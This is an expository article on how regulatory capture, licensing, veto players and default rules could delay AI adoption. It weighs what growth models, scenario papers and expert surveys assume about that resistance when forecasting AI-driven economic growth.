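# Incumbent Resistance and Veto Points in Forecasts of AI-Driven Growth

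## Growth forecasts, incumbents and veto points

Institutional resistance is the blocking or delay of a technology through law, regulation, licensing, contract or politics. It matters for forecasts of economic growth from artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters who expect fast growth also expect machines to take over a large share of the work people now do, and much of that work is governed by licences, permits, union contracts or statutes. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for the past 150 years. Some people in the AI industry expect 10, 15 or even 30 percent. Whether growth comes anywhere near those rates depends partly on who can block the use of AI and for how long.

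### Levels and rates

Few people have a feel for how growth compounds over a decade or two, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first deciding how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the yearly growth rate that would get it there. That rate is the ratio of later output to present output, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is today.

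| Growth per year | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The bottom row is what economists call explosive growth, in which world output grows about 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count a year as explosive only if world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier value, so a rebound from a crash does not qualify. Countries catching up with richer ones have grown at double-digit rates many times, as one of the debaters in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out. But the world economy has never doubled every two to three years, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that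 even rapid catch-up growth has not reached that pace.

A delay raises the growth rate needed afterward by more than one might expect. If output is to double in 15 years but grows only 2 percent a year for the first five, it must grow 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten. For a tenfold rise, the same delay raises the required rate from 16.6 percent to almost 25 percent a year.

This applies even more strongly to a level effect, a one-time rise in output that raises the growth rate only while it is happening. A tenfold gain means growth of 58 percent a year if it takes five years, but only 8 percent if it takes thirty. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that in their own argument from rapid automation, growth never reaches an explosive rate in any year if the gain is spread over a long enough period. So a group that can slow a technology but not stop it may still determine whether a forecast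 comes true.

### Why machines could speed growth, and what holds them back

In a standard growth model, output comes from capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. A society can use its output to build more capital but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to work with and adds less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it slows growth. If machines can do the workers' jobs, this constraint disappears, because investment then adds to the workforce as well as the equipment. More output pays for more machines, which produce more output. Moll and Imas think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they nonetheless stress that it is consistent with standard theory.

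Research is a second source of faster growth, because any number of factories can use a new idea at once. Doubling the inputs to an economy, including ideas, can therefore more than double its output. Erdil and Besiroglu show that in models of this type, growth tends to accelerate without limit when AI can substitute for human labour, even if new ideas get steadily harder to find.

Bottlenecks are the main economic counterweight to AI-driven growth. In a task-based model, output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that these tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Total output then stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite, and the tasks done by people, who improve slowly, hold back the rest. In a 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones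 notes that software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so an infinite supply would make the country about 2 percent richer.

According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), summarising Jones, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has continued at 2 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take the underlying idea from the economist William Baumol: as automated goods become cheap, spending shifts towards whatever remains expensive to produce. They show that growth can stay steady even when nearly everything is automated.

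A task may stay with people because no machine can do it, or because law or contract reserves it for them even though AI could do it. Tasks of the second kind are protected tasks. The reason a task stays with people hardly matters for growth calculations. Erdil and Besiroglu use "artificial bottleneck" for laws that would bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision.

### Incumbents and regulatory capture

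An incumbent is a firm, profession, union or agency that gains from the current way of producing something and would lose if it were replaced. Examples include railroads when trucks arrived and taxi drivers now that there are driverless cars.

The classic account of how incumbents use the state is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. It starts from the government's power to coerce, which no firm has. An industry can use that power to obtain four things: cash, control over the entry of rivals, measures against substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. Because every newcomer to the industry would claim a share of the cash, Stigler expected any industry or occupation with enough political strength to seek control of entry instead. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier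 since its creation in 1938. Building unions used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials.

Stigler argues that a democracy tolerates this, even though the losers outnumber the winners, because paying attention takes effort. A voter who loses a few dollars to a rule has no reason to study it, while the industry that gains millions has a strong reason to do so and can offer a political party votes and money.

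Stigler tested the idea on trucks. By the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads, every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that ran between stations and so competed with the trains. Across the country, states permitted heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail hauls were longer (which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads) and where the roads were better. These three factors explain about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A similar test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker results, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

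Stigler's thesis is now usually called regulatory capture, meaning the use of a regulator's powers to serve the industry or profession it regulates, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never appears in his article. Stigler's most famous claim was that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry". That goes too far, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Conversable Economist (2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which a rule can do real good and still shelter established firms. For example, US regulators require proof that a new drug is safe and effective. Patients may well benefit, but a large company can bear the cost of that proof far more easily than a small innovator.

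Newcomers can lobby too. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* that the two companies spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in six months. According to the article, they did not get everything they asked for, even though the governor backed both companies' priorities.

### Veto players

Lobbying matters only where somebody has the power to stop a measure or let it through. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, called the people and bodies whose agreement is needed to change a law or rule veto players. Greece's parliament can change a statute by itself, while in the United States the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrides the president. Policy changes less when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart.

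For example, suppose the possible rules for some use of AI run from 0 (forbidden) to 10 (unrestricted), the present rule is at 2, and each player prefers rules closer to a favourite point. A player whose favourite is 4 will accept anything between 2 and 6, while a player at 9 will accept anything above 2. If both must agree, they can loosen the rule as far as 6. Requiring the agreement of a third player at 3 would lower that limit to 4, and a third player at 1 would block any change.

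If two veto players sit at 4 and 9 on a policy scale, adding a third at 5 makes no difference, because any change that suits the first two also suits the third. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calls such a player "absorbed". Simply counting chambers and agencies can therefore exaggerate how hard a rule is to change.

Tsebelis cites the European Union, whose governments used to decide by unanimity in practice, making each one a veto player. In 1987 they introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The episode fits the theory, though governments that agree to give up their vetoes presumably also want the legislation.

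A veto point is a stage in a decision, such as a licence, a permit, a vote or a court ruling, at which somebody can stop a change. A veto player is a person or body that holds a veto, but people without one can still influence the decision at a veto point. A drivers' union with no vote on a bill, for example, can press a governor to veto it. Tsebelis's basic count of veto players includes presidents, chambers and parties but leaves out courts and agencies. In his theory, though, judges and officials may make the rules themselves when the veto players cannot agree.

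### The default rule

Veto points protect the default rule, whether it favours caution or speed. The default rule is what the law allows if nobody acts, which is either use without permission or no use until permission is given. If the present rule on the earlier scale moves to 8, with players still at 4 and 9, the player at 9 rejects any tightening and the player at 4 rejects any loosening. The same holds for every rule between 4 and 9. Veto points therefore slow uses of AI that need permission, and they also slow bans on uses that are already legal.

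Massachusetts had the first kind of default for driverless taxis. In spring 2026 the governor's office planned to legalise them through a provision in an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. The governor dropped the provision after labour leaders objected, among them the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. The drivers only had to keep the existing law in place, which did not require winning a vote. Wilkins (2026) describes the episode in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, drawing on reporting by the *Boston Globe*.

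Chatbots in New York are the reverse case, because people there already use them legally and those who want restrictions must change the law. Both chambers of the legislature had passed bills to regulate chatbots and data centres by October 2026, but Gonzalez (2026), in *New York still needs more AI regulation*, was still urging the governor to sign them. The governor could hold up a restriction just as a governor in Massachusetts had held up a permission. Holding up a bill does not necessarily kill it, and by 9 November the governor had signed one measure, which limits the chatbot features that companies may offer to children (Lewis, 2026, *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul*). An outright ban would have to pass the same stages against stronger opposition.

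Whether a technology is allowed by default can differ between places, and between uses of the same software. Driverless cars were already on the streets of Houston when a new Texas law set safety rules for them, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A chatbot generally needs no permission to explain a disease to a reader, but practising medicine without a licence is a crime. A count of a country's veto points is therefore of little use in forecasting AI-driven growth unless one also knows which default they protect for each use.

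### Delay from other causes

Adoption can be slow for reasons other than incumbent resistance. Some delay comes from technical limits, such as those exposed when a Waymo car drove into flood water in Houston in April 2026. Some comes from the time firms need to reorganise. Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. A government that halts the training of a dangerous model, or a laboratory that holds one back, is acting for safety rather than to protect an old way of producing something. Erdil and Besiroglu group limits on large training runs, bans on particular uses and copyright restrictions together as regulation, so readers have to separate these measures to work out what the two assume about incumbents.

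A rough test is to imagine the rule or contract gone tomorrow. If a machine would take over the task within months, the obstacle was institutional. If the machine would still fail, or the firm would still need years to reorganize around it, most of the delay had other causes. Actual cases are often mixed, because a real technical fault gives opponents their best argument.

Resistance can be justified. Erdil and Besiroglu allow that rules which prevent explosive growth may be prudent, and a driver who fights for a livelihood is protecting something that output figures do not measure. Tsebelis argues more generally that whether people like what keeps a rule stable depends on whether they like the rule. A drug-approval rule may save lives and also shelter large companies, and a growth forecast should include the delay it causes whether or not the rule is a good one.

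## What formal growth models assume about political resistance

Few formal growth models have an equation for delay caused by political resistance, but every model of AI-driven growth makes an assumption about it, because its author has to decide how much work AI will do. The assumption appears at the step where the model goes from the tasks AI can do to the tasks it actually does. In some models the two are identical, which amounts to assuming no resistance. Other authors make the same assumption in their equations and then argue in the text that politics probably won't matter much. A few multiply what AI can do by an adoption rate, a fraction between 0 and 1 that covers everything keeping AI out of use, from high prices to hostile licensing boards.

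How much political resistance affects a forecast also depends on the date and territory the forecast covers. A ten-year delay can make a forecast for 2035 badly wrong but barely affect the accuracy of one for 2100. A ban in one country affects a forecast for that country more than one for the world.

### Where protected tasks enter

Erdil and Besiroglu give a formula for how much output can depend on protected tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot cheaply automate, and let ρ be a negative number that measures the strength of bottlenecks between tasks, with lower values meaning worse bottlenecks. Suppose machines supply the automated tasks in practically unlimited amounts and all workers move to the remaining tasks. Output then rises by a factor of f^((1 − ρ)/ρ). If f is 10 percent and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold.

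Protected tasks count towards f. If the law reserves another 10 percent of tasks for people, f rises from 10 to 20 percent and the gain falls from 100-fold to 25-fold.

Licences can reduce the gain further, because they usually limit who may enter an occupation as well as reserving its work. The 100-fold gain depends on displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks, so that each has ten times as many people as before. If licensing boards keep the newcomers out, the exponent becomes 1/ρ and the gain is only 10-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that treating machine output as unlimited exaggerates the gains when f and ρ are close to zero, and they consider this argument weaker than their others. But the formula can represent legal restrictions, which most models do not.

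### Models that leave politics out

The research institute Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a computer model in which investment in chips and research adds computing power, which lets AI do more tasks, and part of the extra output funds further investment. A single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, sets investment to maximize the value of a representative household's consumption over time.

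That set-up excludes politics by assumption. In Tsebelis's terms, it has one veto player, who wants higher consumption. It also has only one household, so the lawyer who loses work and the client who saves the fee are the same person, and nobody has a reason to resist.

GATE includes adjustment costs. To add an amount I to a capital stock K, the planner must pay I plus aI²/2K, where a is a length of time. If a is one year, expanding the stock by 10 percent in a year costs 5 percent extra, and doubling it costs 50 percent extra. This represents the added cost of building factories and data centres quickly. Slow permits for data centres would work somewhat like a higher value of a. A rule that only a human may act as a judge would not, because it restricts how a machine may be used, and paying more for the machine does not remove that restriction.

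In *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, Epoch AI put growth during automation at 2 to 20 times the usual rate of about 3 percent and advised readers not to treat the outputs as precise predictions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the default settings produce 23 percent growth in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent when that share reaches between 50 and 70 percent.

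Potlogea and Ho then switch on three optional frictions. Developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how far automation can go, and workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth still reaches 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The restriction on workers has the same effect as a closed profession, although Epoch added it to represent the difficulty of changing jobs. But none of these frictions prevents a machine from doing a task it can do, so the 12 percent figure is little evidence of how growth would survive organised opposition.

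GATE also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when the largest announced commitments were around $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho list expected regulatory barriers among the possible reasons for the gap, along with taxes on high returns, the cost of robots and conformism. They cannot identify the main reason, so the gap cannot be used to measure how much resistance investors expect.

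Users of GATE can cap the size of training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models, to simulate regulation. Rules against automating occupations such as lawyers and judges appear only as a possible future addition. Such a rule would cap the share of tasks that AI can take over, which in the model depends only on computing power. The blog post *On Not Feeling the AGI* objects that Epoch skipped the most interesting questions by ignoring regulatory, legal and social friction. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes GATE's growth rates as a forecast, but it has less force against GATE as a study of what would happen without such friction.

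Other models also omit political resistance, though they are built differently. The research organisation RAND compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them. Annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World. RAND assumes that firms deploy these systems successfully and calls the result an upper bound. A law requiring human sign-off everywhere would keep a country closer to Tool World even if it had Agent World's technology. However, the two worlds also differ in what AI can do, so the 3.8 points don't measure how much growth such a law would prevent.

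*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18 percent a year. The 20 years are an input to the model, so someone who expects strong resistance can account for it only by changing the date of full automation.

### Davidson and Benjamin Jones

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) asks whether explosive growth could begin before 2100. Davidson argues that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. Davidson estimates a more than one-in-three chance that robots able to do any job more cheaply than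 a person would lead to explosive growth.

According to Davidson, 30 percent growth would take AI that greatly speeds up automation across a wide range of tasks, including the work of putting new technology into use. Resistance could affect that last step, but Davidson mentions regulation only in a list of bottlenecks, alongside mining, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust. Davidson responds that the incentives to remove bottlenecks will be huge, and that a single country that removes them "would be sufficient". Davidson guesses that the chance of any of these bottlenecks preventing 30 percent growth is under half, but acknowledges spending "very little time" on the issue and gives no separate estimate for regulation.

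The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, took politics much more seriously in a review of the report, *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* Jones calls 30 percent growth very unlikely. Growth that fast would soon make much equipment and training worthless. Airlines and pilots, for example, would try to block whatever replaced the aeroplane. Governments already struggle to protect displaced workers at ordinary growth rates. Jones adds that most of the world's people live in countries that have not managed to use existing technology, often because of how those countries are governed.

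Davidson replied that regulation would stop AI from directly replacing professionals in many places, but that AI could do most of the work while a qualified human gives legal approval. Places with looser rules would prosper, and others would copy them. Benjamin Jones answered that displaced doctors and lawyers would fight this too, and that if the law still requires them for part of the job, the bottleneck returns. Governments would also hesitate to dismiss their own workers, who often have powerful unions.

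Who is right about the sign-off requirement depends on how much work the law requires for each sign-off. If a doctor who used to spend 20 minutes on each case can sign off on an AI's conclusion in one minute, the same number of doctors can handle 20 times as many cases. If the law requires a full second examination, that number changes little. A rule requiring "human oversight" could mean either.

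Jones and Davidson also disagree about what happens if AI takes over half of all tasks and performs them without limit. Jones estimates that income per person would rise by 50 percent, while Davidson, assuming milder bottlenecks, calculates a fourfold increase. Over ten years, those gains would mean annual growth of about 4 percent and 15 percent, respectively. A forecaster who thinks the law will protect half the economy from automation therefore needs a view on bottlenecks to predict growth.

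Davidson concedes that political resistance "could delay things significantly", but argues that it could not prevent explosive growth permanently, because one permissive region would either persuade the others to follow or come to dominate world output. How long it would take to dominate depends on the region's initial size. If a region with 1 percent of world output grows at 30 percent a year and the rest of the world at 3 percent, the region needs about 20 years to reach half of the total. Even then, world output is growing at only about 16 percent a year. A region that starts with a quarter of world output reaches half in less than five years. Davidson's argument is strong for a question about 2100, but for a forecast about 2040 it holds only if the permissive region is large and starts soon.

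### Erdil and Besiroglu on regulation

Erdil and Besiroglu give the regulation objection a full section. They describe three ways in which governments could slow the economic effects of AI.

- Governments could restrict large training runs or make them more expensive. Runs beyond about 10^27 operations need so much hardware that enforcement should be feasible for some time.
- Laws could create artificial bottlenecks by keeping AI out of certain kinds of work.
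- Courts or legislatures could use intellectual property law to keep developers from training on certain data, which would make AI less profitable and discourage investment.

They concede that the objection is more plausible than it was a decade ago, because AI now depends on vast, visible computing facilities. A frightening AI failure could also prompt governments to act. Even so, they judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth.

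They argue that AI that could replace most human labour might raise output by several orders of magnitude, which gives governments a powerful reason to allow it and everyone else a reason to evade restrictions. National security also gives governments a reason to allow it, since none wants to hold back while its rivals proceed.

Training also keeps getting cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the efficiency of image-recognition software doubles every 9 to 16 months. If efficiency doubled once a year, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about a thousandth as many in ten years, and better chips would make each operation cheaper. The human brain shows that intelligence can run on very little energy and data, so in principle the cost could fall much further. Enforcing limits on training would then require increasingly intrusive surveillance, possibly worldwide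 and for decades. The closest precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer is England's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated.

Cheaper computing makes limits on training runs hard to enforce and may also help developers get around data restrictions. It has little effect on rules about who may sign a prescription or argue a case, because courts and hospitals are easy to inspect and the cost of software doesn't affect whether a judge will accept a filing written with it.

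Erdil and Besiroglu conclude only that there is no compelling reason to be confident that regulation would hold growth at historical rates for several decades. Regulation could fall short of that and still cut growth from 30 percent a year to 10. They accept that it may cause delay, and they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Their verdict of "unlikely" therefore doesn't justify ignoring resistance in a forecast for the next 15 years.

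### The nuclear comparison

Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear energy. Arms control is imperfect and has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. They think the incentives to adopt AI are more like the incentives to build nuclear weapons, because AI has far more potential economic value than nuclear power and might also bring overwhelming military advantage.

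The comparison works reasonably well for training the most capable models. A government that fears falling behind can decide to build a model without asking hospitals or bar associations. Oddly, Erdil and Besiroglu compare limits on training runs to existing restrictions on nuclear power, a case they consider the worse guide.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works badly for AI's use in the wider economy. A state gets much of the value of a nuclear weapon by having it, but it gets growth from AI only if many firms, clinics and public offices use AI openly, each under whatever default rule applies to that use. AI is more like a power station in this way, since a power station needs a licence and a site and has neighbours who can object. A government can move quickly on one use of a technology while its own regulators hold back another. The United States kept thousands of warheads through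 decades in which its utilities started building hardly any new reactors.

Arms control offers little reassurance about fast growth. Some 80 years after the first bomb, nine states have nuclear weapons. They include the United States, China and India, so AI that spread only that far would still reach roughly half of the world economy, but it would take a long time.

The best reason to side with Erdil and Besiroglu is the size of the potential gain from AI. Countries that did without nuclear power gave up fairly little, because they could use coal and gas instead. A rule that cost a country most of its potential income would come under much greater pressure. Stigler's account of regulation is a reason for some caution, because patients who would each save a little on medical bills are a weak lobby against doctors who would lose their incomes. But AI companies are a strong lobby, and the outcome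 may depend on how much they care about the particular market.

### Adoption rates in the Anthropic Institute scenarios

Forecasters can also quantify how widely people use AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) does this. It is a September working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks that people or firms actually carry out with AI (diffusion), and the productivity gain on each instance. For example, reviewing contracts is a task, and reviewing one contract is an instance.

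| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion across those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all task instances done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the path without AI | | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, diffusion is 40 percent and the gain per instance is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57 percent. Multiplying 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 together, and then by labour's 60 percent share of income, gives a rise in productivity of about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because the economy also accumulates capital.

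The starting value for diffusion, 10 percent, has some evidence behind it. In late 2025, according to Census Bureau surveys, 18 percent of US firms used AI, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because firms that use AI do so for only a few tasks and only some of the time. The 2030 values are assumptions. Korinek and colleagues note that people have taken up chatbots faster than these values imply, while older technologies generally spread much more slowly.

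The model behind Anthropic's interactive *What will our economic future look like?* explicitly omits political economy, among other forces, and the interactive version also leaves out policy responses. If these scenarios include resistance at all, it is in the diffusion numbers, where it can't be separated from cost, habit and slow reorganisation. Task coverage and diffusion always enter the model as a product, so halving one has the same effect as halving the other. A low result could therefore mean that AI could not do the work or that the law did not allow it.

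Diffusion also has a ceiling of 100 percent in every scenario, including the modest one, so resistance can slow diffusion but can't reserve any task for people permanently. The ceiling doesn't affect the 2030 results, because the 2030 values are set directly, but it would affect any extension of the curves. The affected occupations include law, teaching and much of medicine, where licences are common. The equations allow a different diffusion rate for each task, so a user could model slower diffusion in those professions, but the three published scenarios use averages.

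A more serious problem is that diffusion does not respond to AI's effects on workers. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) reaches 17.9 percent by 2030, and their wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. These occupations make up 62 percent of US employment. It is hard to believe that such a large and well-connected group would not demand protection, yet the scenario still assumes that diffusion reaches 60 percent.

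Wages in all other occupations, however, end up 34 percent higher, and the total gain in output is almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so a government could in principle compensate them. Korinek and colleagues estimate that this would take transfers of about 9 percent of GDP, and they know of no precedent for that. Whether the extreme scenario is politically possible may depend on whether voters expect the government to make those transfers. Anthropic reports that some of the economists who reviewed the model considered the scenario more of a thought experiment.

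### The low estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Potlogea and Ho give it as an increase in US GDP of less than 2 percent over ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu uses much the same multiplication as Korinek and colleagues, who credit the approach to that work. He estimates that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He estimates that AI cuts the total cost of each of these tasks by around 14 percent, so productivity rises by about 0.7 percent over the decade.

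The 23 percent is an adoption rate. Without it, the productivity gain would be about 2.9 percent, more than four times as large. The rate comes from research on when computer vision becomes cheap enough to replace workers, so it reflects cost, not licences or unions. The modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues produces almost the same gain from different assumptions. It assumes that AI affects 20 percent of tasks and that diffusion is 20 percent, which gives 4 percent of task instances and a productivity gain of 0.7 percent, although by 2030 instead of over ten years.

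In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel apply Acemoglu's formula using their own reading of the evidence. They estimate that AI could add 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The median estimate, 0.68, would make productivity about 7 percent higher after ten years. Korinek and colleagues place this work near their "substantial" scenario, so its estimates are low only compared with forecasts of 10 or 30 percent growth.

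Aghion and Bunel make a second estimate, of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year, by assuming that AI will raise productivity growth as much as electricity and information technology did. The estimate has no separate adoption rate, but strikes, licensing fights and slow reorganisation limited growth in those earlier periods, so it already includes the effects of limited adoption and an ordinary amount of resistance.

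Anyone who adjusts these low estimates for politics therefore risks counting the same obstacle twice. A law that stops firms from automating a task makes no difference if automating it would have been too expensive anyway. In Acemoglu's calculation, resistance can only affect the 4.6 percent of tasks that firms would want to automate, and blocking all of them would lower GDP growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point a year over the decade. The same political assumption could take many percentage points off the growth rate in GATE, where AI takes over every task it can do.

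## What surveys, scenarios and sceptics assume about it

Forecasts based on judgement carry the same risk of double counting. Someone who predicts 3 percent growth has already considered what AI will be able to do, what it will cost, how fast firms will reorganise and who will object, but usually reports only the final figure. Readers can tell how much politics affected it only from the question the forecaster answered and the reasons they gave.

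### The 2026 survey

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected such judgements from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from AI companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

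Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, machines surpass people at most mental and physical tasks. Respondents judged how likely each scenario was and how much growth would follow. They also gave an unconditional forecast, their best guess with everything taken into account.

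Karger and colleagues told respondents that the descriptions covered what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. The answers are therefore supposed to include resistance already. A reader who lowers the economists' figure for rapid progress to account for licensing boards and unions counts that resistance twice.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress (mean) | Growth by 2050, unconditional | Growth by 2050 if progress is rapid | 80% interval if rapid |
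|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The growth figures are medians for average US growth in 2045–2049. For 2025–2029 the median economist expects 2.5 percent, or 3.3 percent if progress is rapid. The interval runs from the median low estimate to the median high estimate, so it shows how unsure a typical respondent is but does not show outlying views. A quarter of the AI experts expected growth of about 10 percent or more by 2050 under rapid progress. No group's median is close to 10 percent, let alone 30 percent.

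The wording of the question may affect the answers a good deal. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults, and the median answers fitted their "substantial" scenario, in which AI raises output by about 8 percent by 2030. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public expected growth of 2.4 percent a year to 2030, which is the recent rate. Karger and colleagues concede that their respondents may have relied too heavily on past data, which the survey displayed prominently.

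Economists' forecasts of AI use at work are more revealing. Generative AI assisted an estimated 3.35 percent of US work hours in 2024. The median economist expects 10 percent by 2030, and only 24 percent if progress is rapid. Yet Karger and colleagues counted a capability as achieved only if AI could supply it as cheaply and reliably as people do. Unreliability therefore cannot explain why three-quarters of work hours would go without AI in the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms most workers. Law, custom and slow reorganisation could explain it, as could the lack of savings where AI costs as much as a worker. The measure is flawed, though, because when AI takes over a whole job, those hours drop out of the count instead of being recorded as assisted.

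### What the economists wrote about politics

Regulation is not among the six themes that economists mentioned most often when they explained their GDP forecasts. The six were productivity gains from AI, past growth trends, slow adoption and reorganisation, "macroeconomic and political headwinds", extreme outcomes under rapid progress, and demographic limits on the labour force.

The fourth theme mostly covers factors that would slow growth whether or not anyone objected to AI, although it sounds like resistance. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey for general readers, lists trade wars, armed conflict, climate change, political instability, ageing and falling immigration.

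Some economists do mention resistance. One expected GDP growth to change little by 2030 because power plants and robots have to be built first, and added that "regulatory hurdles will slow progress down". Others cited the time it takes to build data centres and power plants, including the time spent getting permits. Still others worried that rapid progress would put so many people out of work that unrest would reduce growth. Unlike resistance from an old licensing rule, this opposition grows with the speed of change. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios use fixed diffusion rates, so they cannot account for this effect.

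As a group, then, the economists treat resistance as one friction among several, and apparently a minor one. Some may have counted it as part of slow adoption. But the instructions mentioned regulation by name, so its absence from the leading themes probably reflects how these economists think. The most optimistic fifth of respondents didn't dwell on it either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh political and structural obstacles.

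The economists took politics much more seriously when the question was about legislation. Seventy-two percent of them wanted a retraining programme for workers displaced by automation, but they gave it a 10 percent chance of becoming law by the end of 2026. For a universal basic income or a job guarantee, the median estimate was below 1 percent. Anyone who doubts that a legislature can quickly pass a popular measure should also doubt that it can quickly repeal an unpopular licensing rule or ban uses of AI that are already legal. Karger and colleagues asked about neither, so the survey doesn't show whether the economists' growth forecasts reflect their pessimism about legislation.

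### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about the economy

The economist Tom Cunningham compiled a table of published forecasts of AI-driven growth for 2025–2035 and concluded that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, someone who predicts 20 percent growth and someone who predicts 2 percent differ mostly over how capable AI will become, and political resistance would explain little of the gap between them.

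Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They split the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts. About 79 percent is each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 5 percent is uncertainty about which scenario will come true. The rest is disagreement between economists, with 16.1 percent over growth within a given scenario and 0.3 percent over how likely rapid progress is. The figures for 2050 are similar.

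This result is weaker than it looks. Disagreement about the odds of rapid progress can only produce disagreement about growth if rapid progress changes growth a lot, and most of these economists think it adds about one percentage point. The contribution of the odds to the variance in growth forecasts rises with the square of that effect, so if the effect were ten times as large, the same disagreement about the odds would contribute a hundred times as much. The paper's appendix illustrates this with an invented example in which one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent. In that example, disagreement about the odds accounts for 11 percent of the variance and disagreement about the effects accounts for 3 percent.

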